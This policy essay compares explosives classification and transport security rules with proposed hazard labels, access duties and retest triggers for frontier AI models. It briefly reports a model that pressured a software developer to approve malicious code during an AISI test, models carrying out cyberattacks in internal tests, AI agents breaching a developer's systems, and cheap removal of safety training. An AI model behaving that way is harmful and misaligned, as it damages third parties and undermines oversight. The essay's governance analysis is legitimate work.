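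The distances are in *The Explosives Regulations 2014, Schedule 5* (2014). For 1,000 kilograms of type 3 explosives, the store must be at least 64 metres from an ordinary building outside the site. The same quantity of another type would need a very different distance:

| 1,000 kg of explosives | Distance to an ordinary building |
|---|---|
| Type 1 (mass explosion), brick store without an earth mound | 392 m |
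| Type 1, brick store with an earth mound | 250 m |
| Type 3 | 64 m |
| Type 4 (the mildest) | 15 m |

The distance for type 3 grows with the quantity, but more slowly. The figures closely follow this formula, where Q is the quantity in kilograms:

distance in metres = 6.4 × ∛Q

The distance is proportional to the cube root of the quantity, so eight times the quantity needs only twice the distance. For 1,000 kilograms, the cube root is 10 and the distance is 64 metres. For 5,000 kilograms, the cube root is about 17.1 and the distance is 109 metres.

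The cube root fits the rule that heat output from burning propellant grows with the two-thirds power of its mass. Heat weakens with the square of the distance, so the distance has to grow with the cube root of the mass to keep a neighbour's exposure constant. An archived Canadian table, *Quantity-Distance Table for Hazard Division 1.3*, has nearly the same figures, with a longest distance of 110 metres for 5 tonnes and 140 metres for 10. Guymon, Liu and Covino also calculated 140 metres for a fire in a confined building.

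The distances also depend on who or what is nearby. The store with the shells can be as close as 32 metres to a railway line and 21 metres to a footpath, where people usually spend less time than they do in a house. It can be as close as 14 metres to another explosives store. If the two stores are any closer, the planner has to treat them as one store with their combined contents when working out the distances to everything else.

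Tall buildings with large glass panels need extra distance from type 1 explosives but not from type 3, because blast is the main danger to glass. This requirement depends on the kind of harm as well as its severity.

A store with mixed contents has to meet the strictest distance for the total quantity. Suppose an unmounded brick store holds 990 kilograms of type 3 fireworks and 10 kilograms of type 1. The law treats the contents as 1,000 kilograms of type 1, so the distance rises from 64 metres to 392. This gives the operator a strong reason to store the 10 kilograms elsewhere or not to disclose them. According to HSE's *Separation distances*, the distances also apply to stores that do not need a licence.

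### Goods listed for their potential for misuse

Most of the duties described so far are meant to prevent accidents or limit their damage. The road and rail rules also have a chapter on theft and misuse, which the Department for Transport's *Security requirements for moving dangerous goods by road and rail* explains. Apart from small loads, all dangerous goods need an identified carrier, secure temporary storage, crews with photographic identification and staff with security training. British employers must keep the training records for at least six years.

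Heavier duties apply to "high consequence dangerous goods", which the rules define as goods with "the potential for misuse in a terrorist event" that could cause mass casualties or mass destruction. The list includes any quantity of packaged explosives from Divisions 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6. It includes Division 1.3 explosives only if they are in compatibility group C, which covers propellants.

The list therefore excludes the 1.3G shells but would include an equal load of 1.3C gun propellant. This is probably because some propellant comes as loose powder that a bomb-maker could use directly, whereas they would have to take the shells apart first. The propellant's carrier needs a security plan and must supervise the vehicle, however small the load.

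The list also includes 15 UN numbers from Division 1.4, several of them for detonators, so explosives with the mildest hazard label can be subject to the strictest security duties. A detonator may do little harm beyond its packaging, but it can set off a much larger charge.

A security plan must name the people responsible, assess the risks at each stage of the journey, set out how staff will report a breach, and limit information about the shipment to people who need it. The company must also test and review the plan periodically. The Department for Transport recommends doing this every year, with exercises such as a simulated hijacking. It also recommends checking that new staff have a five-year employment history without gaps. Its inspectors can make covert visits.

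The legal force of these duties changes when a lorry drives onto a ferry. According to BAM's *Security provisions*, nearly all of the sea code's security chapter consists of recommendations, although national authorities can add their own requirements.

This list is the best precedent in the explosives system for dealing with AI misuse, because it is based on what an attacker could do with the goods. The illustrative AI divisions already assume misuse, so they would not need a second list for that. But a list could cover the AI equivalent of a detonator. For example, a small biology model might do only limited harm by itself but supply the one step that larger models refuse to explain. Its weights would need better security than its division alone would require.

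### What the duties would protect against in AI

Most of the explosives duties have at least a partial AI counterpart.

| Explosives duty | AI problem it would address | Counterpart today |
|---|---|---|
| Approved packaging | Users who get round the safeguards | Tests of safeguards, but no approved designs |
| Labels and documents | Customers who do not know what a model can do | Developers' safety documents, but no common label |
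| Training | Staff who give a model too much access | Company training, but no widely recognised certificate |
| Segregation | Tools that make a model more dangerous | Restricted permissions and sealed test environments |
| Quantity limits | One person running thousands of attacks | Usage limits, often set for commercial reasons |
| Supervision | Misuse or theft that nobody notices | Monitoring of hosted models |
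| Separation distances | Harm that spreads to others | Isolated networks |
| Security plans | Theft of weights, including by staff | Developers' own security rules |

The most useful idea to borrow is compatibility. A tool would be compatible with a model if adding it did not move the configuration into a more severe division. A calculator would nearly always be compatible, but internet access might not be, especially combined with the ability to run code or create accounts. In the AISI test of Claude Mythos 5, internet access let the model pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

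Login credentials need the same treatment. A model that can read one folder is a different hazard from one with an administrator's password for the whole company, even if the weights are identical. Credentials that expire after each task would limit what the model, or anyone who hijacked it, could do later.

AI agents can also pass work to other models. A scheme could copy the rule for mixed fireworks, under which the whole load takes the more severe division. If a model in a milder division can send tasks to one in a more severe division, the combined system would take the latter's division. The scheme should not copy the rule that a lorry and trailer are separate vehicles, because two models on separate computers can work together.

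### A worked limit on simultaneous runs

Limits on copies and computing power would be the counterpart of quantity limits. The Zero Energy results allow a rough calculation. Assume, as before, that each successful attack causes $1 million of damage and that responders stop everything after 48 hours. If every attack succeeds in the median time of 15.4 hours, a customer can complete three attacks one after another before the response. With n runs at a time, the damage is:

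3 × n × $1 million

A cap of 333 simultaneous runs would keep the total just below the $1 billion limit for early harm. If every attack took 5 hours 18 minutes, as the fastest run did, a customer could complete nine in 48 hours, and the cap would have to be 111.

These numbers are only illustrative, but a regulator could derive a duty from a test result in this way, as storage law derives a distance from a quantity of explosives. A customer with ten false names could run ten times as many attacks, so the cap would achieve little unless the developer also had to check who its customers were and watch for accounts that behaved alike.

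Toh and Jain express the general idea mathematically. They define the permitted breadth of access as the widest access at which the expected risk stays below a regulator's limit. Wider access weakens control, so a more capable model must have narrower access. The principle is sensible, but they do not give a way to calculate the risk. Unlike planners with the same table, who will all arrive at 64 metres, two regulators could apply the principle to the same model and reach different answers.

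### Duties by division

The duties in this table are illustrative. They follow from the four AI hazard divisions in the illustrative scheme.

| Duty | Mass harm | Interruptible harm | Targeted harm | Limited harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Isolated network, two people to approve each transfer, frequent simulated thefts | Logged access, limits on outgoing data, yearly simulated theft | Ordinary commercial security | None |
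| Publication of weights | No | No | With a regulator's consent | Yes |
| Users | Vetted organisations | Verified identity, and vetting for sensitive work | Registered account | Anyone |
| Monitoring | Automatic pause | Staff who can pause a run within an hour | Logs, for review after a complaint | None |
| Tools and credentials | Separate approval for each tool, new credentials for each task | Approved list, short-lived credentials | User's choice, except for control of essential services | User's choice |
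| Copies and computing power | Register of copies, low cap on simultaneous runs | Cap on simultaneous runs | None | None |
| Warning to possible victims | Immediate | Immediate | Within 72 hours | None |

The first two duties would depend on the label on the weights, which Fable and Mythos would share, and the rest would depend mainly on the label on the configuration.

The monitoring duties for mass harm and interruptible harm differ in type as well as strictness, because a human team would usually respond too late to stop mass harm.

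The ban on publishing the weights of models in the interruptible division is the most debatable entry. By definition, responders can stop a single attack that uses such a model before it causes serious harm. But anyone could download published weights, and several attackers might strike in the same week, while responders were still busy with the first attack. Toh and Jain list benefits that a ban would sacrifice, including private use on a company's own computers, adaptation to neglected languages and independent research. A regulator could preserve many of these by giving outside researchers supervised access, which Toh and Jain also recommend.

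### Duties under current law

The main US state laws on frontier models impose general duties that are not graded by hazard. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

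A company writes its own published framework and then has to follow it, as with the security plan for high consequence goods. But the transport rules specify who needs a plan by listing the goods, while the state laws mainly use training compute and revenue. As a result, two covered developers with very different models have much the same duties.

The state duties also fall on developers. A firework's label creates duties for the packer, the driver and the storekeeper, but no published framework gives comparable instructions to a cloud company that hosts another firm's weights.

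The reporting deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to stopping one. The simulated attack that doubled every six hours would have done about $4.1 billion of damage after 72 hours, and it would have reached the whole network well before 15 days. A developer can report sooner, but a scheme with an interruptible division needs a duty to warn possible victims immediately, separate from the later report to the state.

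Protecting whistleblowers could help keep the labels accurate. A developer's staff may be the only people who know that a test was too easy or that someone switched off a filter.

China's proposed export controls are closer to transport rules, because they deal with technology moving between countries. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must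 register in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is realistic, since an export licence can do little about a file that people around the world have already downloaded. The simplified licensing is harder to defend as a protection against misuse, because it would apply lighter checks to the exports a government is least able to reverse. Its purpose may be mainly commercial, since China's developers publish many of the best open-weight models.

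### Where copying defeats the rules

The largest difference between fireworks and weights is that weights cost almost nothing to copy. A storekeeper can discover the theft of a box of shells by counting the stock, but this does not work for copied weights because the original stays where it was. A register of authorised copies would help a developer control its own staff, but the developer could not use it to prove that no other copies existed. A stolen copy would also still work after the first attack, whereas a firework can go off only once.

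Separation distances don't work for AI models. The 64-metre rule works because heat weakens as it spreads, but a copied model works equally well at any distance. The nearest substitute is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, which makes them much harder to steal remotely, although staff can still carry them out of the building.

Delay can partly substitute for distance as a safeguard. The Department for Transport advises sites to deter and detect intruders, and to delay them long enough for a response force to arrive. Frontier weights are large files, so limiting the rate of outgoing data can slow a thief. Copying a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. They help only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes, and a thief who can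 compress the file or split it between several routes will need less time.

Nobody can recall leaked weights either, whereas a fireworks company can ask shops to return a faulty batch and will get some boxes back. Toh and Jain argue that once weights are public, the developer loses all control over the copies and cannot monitor their use, update their safeguards or withdraw them. Others can alter a copy and pass it on, so the version people use may differ from the one testers examined. Toh and Jain cite earlier research in which a team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

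Computing power is the main physical limit that remains. Running a stolen frontier model still takes expensive hardware, and running thousands of attacks at once takes a lot of it. Cloud companies could check customers who rent unusually large amounts, much as sellers of explosives check their buyers. These checks would hinder a criminal group more than a government with its own data centres, and they would hinder both less as models of a given capability became cheaper to run.

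### Hosted access and the intrusion at Anthropic

Defenders of handling rules can reply that most of these problems arise only after the weights leave the developer's control. If the developer hosts the model, users can send requests and receive answers without ever holding the weights. The developer can then vet users, limit their runs, monitor what they do, fix a safeguard for everyone at once and close accounts. Being able to cut off access gives the developer more control in one respect than a fireworks manufacturer, which cannot disable fireworks it has already sold.

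The reply holds as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and knows who its users are. An intrusion in October 2026 partly tested both conditions. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They said they had reached salary records and internal messages.

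Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said exposed some customer contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

The incident gives some support to hosted access, since intruders inside the business systems did not obtain the weights. But it is only weak evidence that they could not have done so, because the public account does not establish whether Cathedral's agents tried, or how much further they could have gone with more time. Internal messages could also help a later attacker work out who has access to the weights and whom to impersonate.

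The customer details matter for the other condition, vetting, because a thief who can pose as a vetted organisation can misuse a hosted model without the weights. Contact and account details are not passwords, but they help a thief write a convincing false message to a customer. A developer that relies on vetting therefore has to protect its customer records as part of the model's security.

Cathedral's agents got in through a weakness similar to the one transport companies have when they hire other hauliers. The Department for Transport tells those companies to make sure that their subcontractors comply with the security rules and, where necessary, have a tested security plan. An AI developer should apply the same rule to its software suppliers. It could usefully test its own plan by giving a hired team the foothold that Cathedral's agents had and telling the team to try to get the weights.

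## Reclassifying after a change

A hazard label describes a product as tested, so it can become wrong when somebody changes the product. The explosives rules list the changes that require a new classification. This works fairly well when the manufacturer makes the change, but less well when a customer repacks the goods. An AI model's label can also become wrong after a change by the developer or a customer, and the model's hazard can rise even when nobody has changed it.

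### What counts as a new product

Under the UN rules, every new explosive product needs a classification before anyone offers it for transport. A product is new if the national authority thinks it involves any of the following:

- an explosive substance or mixture that differs significantly from those already classified
- a new design of article, or an article containing a new explosive substance or mixture
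- a new design of package, including a new type of inner packaging

Packaging is on the list because, according to a note to the rule, a fairly minor change to an inner or outer package "can convert a lesser hazard into a mass explosion hazard". For example, if cardboard dividers stop one item from setting off the next, a box without them might explode all at once.

The list covers changes that people make, but not ageing. The propellant that caught fire at the Milan plant in 2007 had probably run out of stabilizer. It had changed since testers classified it, but on a plain reading it was not a new product.

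An AI scheme could copy the list with few changes. Further training corresponds to a new mixture, and new tools or safeguards to a new package. The phrase "differs significantly" would be harder to apply, because developers update models far more often than manufacturers redesign packaged fireworks.

### The squibs in the steel cupboard

The rule can fail further down the supply chain, where people may not know what the authority classified. Gillett (2025), in *Procedures for the Classification of Explosives*, a working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the example of an airline's engineering store. The store receives a fibreboard box of 40 squibs, small explosive devices for the fire-extinguisher bottles in aircraft engines. Staff add the squibs to the inventory, take them out of the box and keep them in a steel cupboard.

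Later, someone at another site needs a few squibs, and the original box may be gone. The shipper finds the UN number and division in the inventory, remembers that the squibs arrived in fibreboard, sees that the packing instruction permits fibreboard, and chooses a fibreboard box of a suitable size. But the classification may apply only to one design of box, in which case the label may no longer be valid.

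Gillett proposed that manufacturers and distributors should make the classification available to shippers and others in the supply chain. The proposal is a recommendation and prescribes no method. This seems weak when a mistake could create a mass explosion hazard, although a strict duty would be hard to enforce on every storekeeper who splits a box.

A software company that buys access to an AI model is in much the same position as the airline store. If it knows the model's division but not the configuration tested, it cannot tell whether the division still applies once it connects the model to a payment system. An AI scheme could require developers to disclose the tested configuration. This would take little work, because a developer could publish one record for all its customers.

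### Samples that nobody has fully tested

A new explosive often has to be shipped to a laboratory before anyone can classify it, so the rules allow a provisional classification. Guillet (2025), in *How to classify samples?*, explains that this classification is based on the available information and uses the highest level of hazard in case of doubt.

*DOT-SP 8228* (2022), a permit from PHMSA, the US regulator of dangerous goods transport, allows the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to transport explosive samples to a laboratory without prior examination, classification or approval. The exemption is sensible, since an investigator may need the laboratory to identify the sample.

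Research chemists have a related problem when a new compound contains chemical groups associated with explosive behaviour but the laboratory has made only a few grams, too little for the full tests. The Model Regulations (United Nations, 2025) include provisions on classifying these energetic samples. ICAO's *Draft Amendments to Part 2 of the Technical Instructions* (2025) sets out the version for air transport.

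Under the draft, a sender may ship such a sample as a self-reactive substance instead of an explosive, with up to 200 grams in each outer package. A self-reactive substance is one that can decompose strongly without air. The sample must not contain a known explosive, have shown explosive effects in tests, or be a compound designed as a practical explosive. When it decomposes, it must also release less than 1,500 joules per gram if it is a salt or complex, or less than 2,000 for other organic substances.

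A sample with more energy than this must pass two small tests, one of how fast it burns under pressure and one of its explosive power. If it fails, the sender can dilute it or ask the national authority to approve it and set its classification and transport conditions.

These rules make up for missing information by limiting the quantity. An AI regulator could do the same by giving a new model a provisional mass harm label and allowing only a small group of vetted testers to use it, with a cap on simultaneous runs. OpenAI similarly limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group when it first released Astra. The method works only while the developer hosts the model, because anyone who has a copy of published weights can make unlimited copies.

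### What can change an AI model's hazard after release

Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that the risk from a released model can change as people learn more about it and find new ways to enhance it. They recommended repeating the risk assessment and updating the safeguards when that happens. Who can do this depends largely on whether the developer still hosts the model.

| Change | Who would probably know first | Who could act if the developer hosts the model | Who could act if the weights are public |
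|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Whoever does the training | The developer, by testing before release | Nobody reliably |
| New tools | The customer who adds them | The developer, by restricting some connections | Whoever runs the tools |
| More computing power per task | Whoever runs the model | The developer, by limiting runs | Cloud companies, for large users |
| Better elicitation | The user or researcher who finds the method | The developer, by retesting and adding limits | Testers can issue a warning |
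| Removal of safeguards | Whoever removes them | The developer, if it notices | Nobody reliably |
| A newly discovered use | A user, researcher or attacker | The developer, by adding a filter | Defenders can prepare |
| Weaker or stronger defences | Governments and emergency teams | A regulator, by revising the label | A regulator, by revising the label |

Some of these changes can have large effects. Later training produced almost all of Claude Sonnet's recent gains on Anthropic's capability index, and an adapted set-up raised GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by almost 30 percentage points. The second result is more troubling for classification because the model's weights did not change. Neither the index nor ARC-AGI-3 measures harm, so these gains don't show how far a model would move towards a more severe division.

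Cheaper computing power can raise a model's hazard. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network, $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts. If the price fell by three quarters, a person could launch about 240 for the same money, even though the model would be no better at each attack.

Removing the safeguards from published weights would not require a new classification, because testers would already have classified the weights without them.

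Sometimes people learn something new about a model that hasn't changed. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. This was in effect an upward reclassification, although Anthropic was rating a risk across its models rather than the hazard of a single model.

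Changes in defences can move a model between divisions in either direction. In the simulated attack from the illustrative scheme, a model belongs in the mass harm division if the number of victims doubles every four hours. If responders needed 24 hours instead of 48, the attack would reach 64 organisations instead of 4,096, and the model would belong in the interruptible division. A committee could make this change for every model at once by revising the standard response.

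### When to test again

An explosives authority can usually rely on the manufacturer to know when it has made a new product, but a customer or an outside researcher may learn of a change in an AI model before its developer does. An AI regulator therefore needs retest triggers, which are events or dates that require a new test.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, had two triggers. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the training method. If both triple, effective compute rises ninefold. The other was the passage of three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and tools.

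Anthropic later lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company had found that testing every three months led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. The version of the policy that took effect in May 2025 kept the six-month trigger. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate how much fine-tuning and elicitation were adding to a model's capabilities.

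The compute trigger applies to new models and models still in training, but if users find better tools for a released model, only the calendar trigger can lead to its reclassification.

Under a margin rule, by contrast, a regulator would set a threshold well above the best current model, then use the pace of progress to estimate when a new model might reach it. The best-known measure of that pace is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may finish much faster than the expert.

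Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the threshold is m times as high as the best current model, the time until a new model reaches it is:

time = 3.6 months × log₂(m)

In November 2026, the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. A threshold four times higher, at 108 hours, is two doublings away. If the trend continued, a model would reach it in about 7.2 months, around the end of June 2027.

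The doubling in time horizon is a trend across successive models. Better tools may improve what an existing model can do, but the trend can't be used to predict by how much. The 7.2 months is an estimate of when some new model may need a more severe label. An older model needs a separate test to show whether its label is still right.

A margin of a given size now lasts about half as long as it used to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an earlier paper on the same measure, estimated the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

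| Threshold compared with the best current model | Time to reach it if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 8 times | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| 16 times | 14.4 months | 28 months |

### A worked calendar

Suppose a developer tests the best model in the world on 1 January and estimates its time horizon at a quarter of the threshold. Assume also that later models follow METR's trend and that the developer's effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration in its current policy.

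| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Test under Anthropic's original three-month trigger |
| About 19 April | A new model reaches the threshold, if the January estimate was half the true value |
| 1 July | Test under the later six-month trigger |
| Early August | A new model reaches the threshold, if the January estimate was correct |
| Mid-August | Effective compute has grown fourfold |

If the January estimate was correct, the six-month trigger leaves about five weeks to strengthen the safeguards. If the estimate was half the true value, the six-month test comes about ten weeks too late. The three-month trigger would be barely in time either way. The compute trigger comes last in both cases.

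An error of this size is realistic. METR (2026) put the uncertainty in its estimates at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and higher for recent models. To allow for this, a regulator would have to treat a fourfold margin as a twofold one, which lasts 3.6 months at the current pace.

Anthropic had a good reason for testing less often, but a regulator could avoid most of the problem with two kinds of test. Testers could run a quick screen every three months and a full set of tests only if the screen put a model within a factor of two of the threshold. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, so a quarterly screen is practical. A new product should also get the full set of tests, whatever the date.

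### How far to trust the doubling time

The doubling time is better supported than the time horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would shift the 7.2-month estimate by about three weeks at most. But a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

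This favours a threshold set as a multiple of the best current model's time horizon. If METR overestimates every time horizon by the same factor, the multiple is still correct, whereas a fixed threshold of 108 hours would be wrong. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

Individual results can be too uncertain for a fourfold margin. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A threshold at four times the estimate would have been 48 hours, so the tests could not have ruled out that the model had already passed it. Opus 4.6 also came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. At that rate, two releases could exceed a fourfold margin.

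METR has since introduced harder tasks, but testing for a threshold of 108 hours would require tasks that take an expert nearly three working weeks. Testers would have to build these tasks and pay people to attempt them before the models arrived.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between length and difficulty was much more regular above 30 minutes, so this is probably a small problem for frontier models.

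A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the timing of a margin rule, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. If dangerous tasks are as messy as ordinary research, a model may cross the real threshold later than METR's trend implies.

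Progress could also speed up. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This roughly matches the fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the pace doubled again, a fourfold margin would last only 3.6 months.

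Time horizons also vary between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. A software trend is therefore a plausible guide to when cyber hazards will grow, but a poor guide to when biological hazards will. A regulator would need a separate trend for each domain on the label, and would have to rely on scheduled reviews for domains without one.

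### What a new label can do for downloaded weights

If a regulator moves a model into a more severe division, the developer can apply the new duties almost at once to the copies it hosts, but not to weights that people have already downloaded.

A new label would still have some effect. Websites could stop distributing the file, and cloud companies could refuse to run it for customers they had not checked. A hospital that had installed the model could disconnect it from sensitive systems. But these steps depend on people following the rules, and they would not stop an attacker who had a private copy and suitable computers.

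The most useful result of reclassifying public weights upward would probably be the warning to defenders, which can reduce harm even though the weights remain just as capable. Defenders could download the weights, find out which of their systems the model can break into, and repair those systems. For a biological hazard, health services could prepare for the most likely forms of misuse, although this might take years.

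The new label would come too late to inform the most important decision, whether to publish. A scheme for AI therefore needs to be more cautious before release than the explosives rules are. It could use a provisional label, an expiry date or a safety margin.

| | Provisional label | Expiry date | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The model stays in the worst plausible division until testers finish | The label lapses unless testers renew it | The model must be well below the limit before release |
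| Best use | A new hosted model | A hosted model that people keep improving | Weights that a developer wants to publish |
| Main cost | Useful models reach customers later | Testers repeat work on models that have not changed | Some harmless models stay unpublished |
| Effect after weights are public | None on existing copies | Warns users who check the label | Has already allowed for some later gains |

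A provisional label suits the period when testers know least about a model. The main danger is commercial pressure to treat an unfinished test as a pass. As with an explosive sample, the model should keep the severe label until the evidence supports a milder one.

An expiry date works better for changes that nobody reports, such as a clever set of instructions spreading among users. The period could start at six months, as in Anthropic's earlier policy, and shorten if retests kept finding large gains. An expiry date would do little for models with public weights, because the file still works after its label expires.

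Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so only a safety margin set beforehand can account for it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend thresholds with enough margin to allow for uncertainty in both the risk estimates and the safeguards. For public weights, the margin also has to cover the tools and further training that users will add, and the cheaper computing they will have, for as long as copies exist.

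In the illustrative scheme, a model goes into the interruptible division or a more severe one if an unchecked attack would cause more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose testers estimate the damage at $400 million. That is below the limit, so a regulator could consent to publication. But a regulator using a fourfold margin would multiply the estimate to $1.6 billion and refuse. The developer could still host the model under the milder label, because it could withdraw the model if a later test gave a worse result.

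The size of the margin would be partly a guess. Four is convenient, but it has no more scientific basis for public weights than two or ten, and testers would need to follow models for several years to see how much users add. A large margin would also hold back models that would never have become dangerous, which would harm researchers and small companies. Until there is better evidence, a larger margin for publication than for hosting seems reasonable, because a mistake about a hosted model is easier to correct.

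Developers can also use the time before release to improve safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next frontier model to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withhold the model while it improves safeguards.

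## Who approves a classification and who must honour it

People who rely on a hazard label have to trust whoever assigned it. For explosives, the producer supplies the evidence, and a national authority with no commercial interest in the product helps decide the classification. Frontier AI developers mostly supply the evidence and decide the classification themselves.

### How producers and authorities share the work

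An explosives producer applying for a classification must give the competent authority, the responsible national body, the names and characteristics of all the explosive substances in the product and the results of all relevant tests. The authority then assigns a division itself or approves one that somebody else has assigned. Under the rules, the substances in a new article are assumed to have been tested and approved already, so the authority can build on that earlier work.

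In March 2025, Gillett told ICAO that several provisions implied an authority's involvement in classification, but that neither the Model Regulations nor the air transport instructions explicitly required it. ICAO's dangerous goods experts had discussed in October 2024 whether the shipper or the authority determines a classification. The discussion indicated that air transport needed an authority's involvement and that both texts were meant to require it. Gillett proposed adding a sentence that would require an authority to approve, make or agree the classification before transport.

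The gap may have done little harm, since many authorities were already involved. AI has no established practice of involving authorities, so a developer could use a similar gap to classify its own model. A scheme for AI should therefore name the decision-maker from the start.

Under Gillett's sentence, each state could decide how much of the work to do. At least one state requires its own authority to classify any explosive transported to, from or within its territory, while others accept a classification from another state's authority. Gillett considers both approaches reasonable, depending on a state's capabilities and its view of the risks. A country without an explosives laboratory saves a lot of money by accepting foreign decisions, but it depends on an authority it can't supervise.

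### The UN committee and its two-year cycle

The authorities apply rules that the UN's committee of experts revises every two years. In the 2023–2024 cycle, its transport subcommittee met four times, for five to ten days each, and the full committee then adopted the results. According to the United Nations, 26 countries took part as full members, including the United States, China and Russia. India, Mexico and Morocco are full members of the transport subcommittee but did not participate. The committee notes the relatively poor participation of developing countries, which are expected to follow the rules.

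The United Nations' *Guiding Principles for the Model Regulations* (2006), a draft from the British expert, records the reasoning behind the rules. Experts may propose a different approach, but they must explain and justify it. An AI committee would need a similar record, because its members would change and the reasons for a threshold would be easy to forget.

A revision can take years to become law. The UN published the twenty-third edition in 2023, and it took effect for air, road and rail on 1 January 2025 and became compulsory at sea a year later. Domestic rules can lag much further. Those Paraguay began applying in November 2024 are based on an edition from 2011.

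### Developers who rate their own models

An AI developer usually writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

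The table gives the results for eight of the companies. G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates.

| Company | Overall score | Governance | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% |

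These scores measure companies' written promises, not their conduct, against a deliberately demanding benchmark. The assessors' organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high mark for audits warrants some caution. The differences between companies are more informative than the low totals. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could probably make up much of the shortfall if they chose to.

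The marks for external audit can also give too favourable an impression. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly yearly reviews of whether it had followed its own procedures, not of whether it had controlled the risks. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them, whereas a fireworks manufacturer whose product burns too fast for Division 1.4 cannot change the time limit. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds, though the timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

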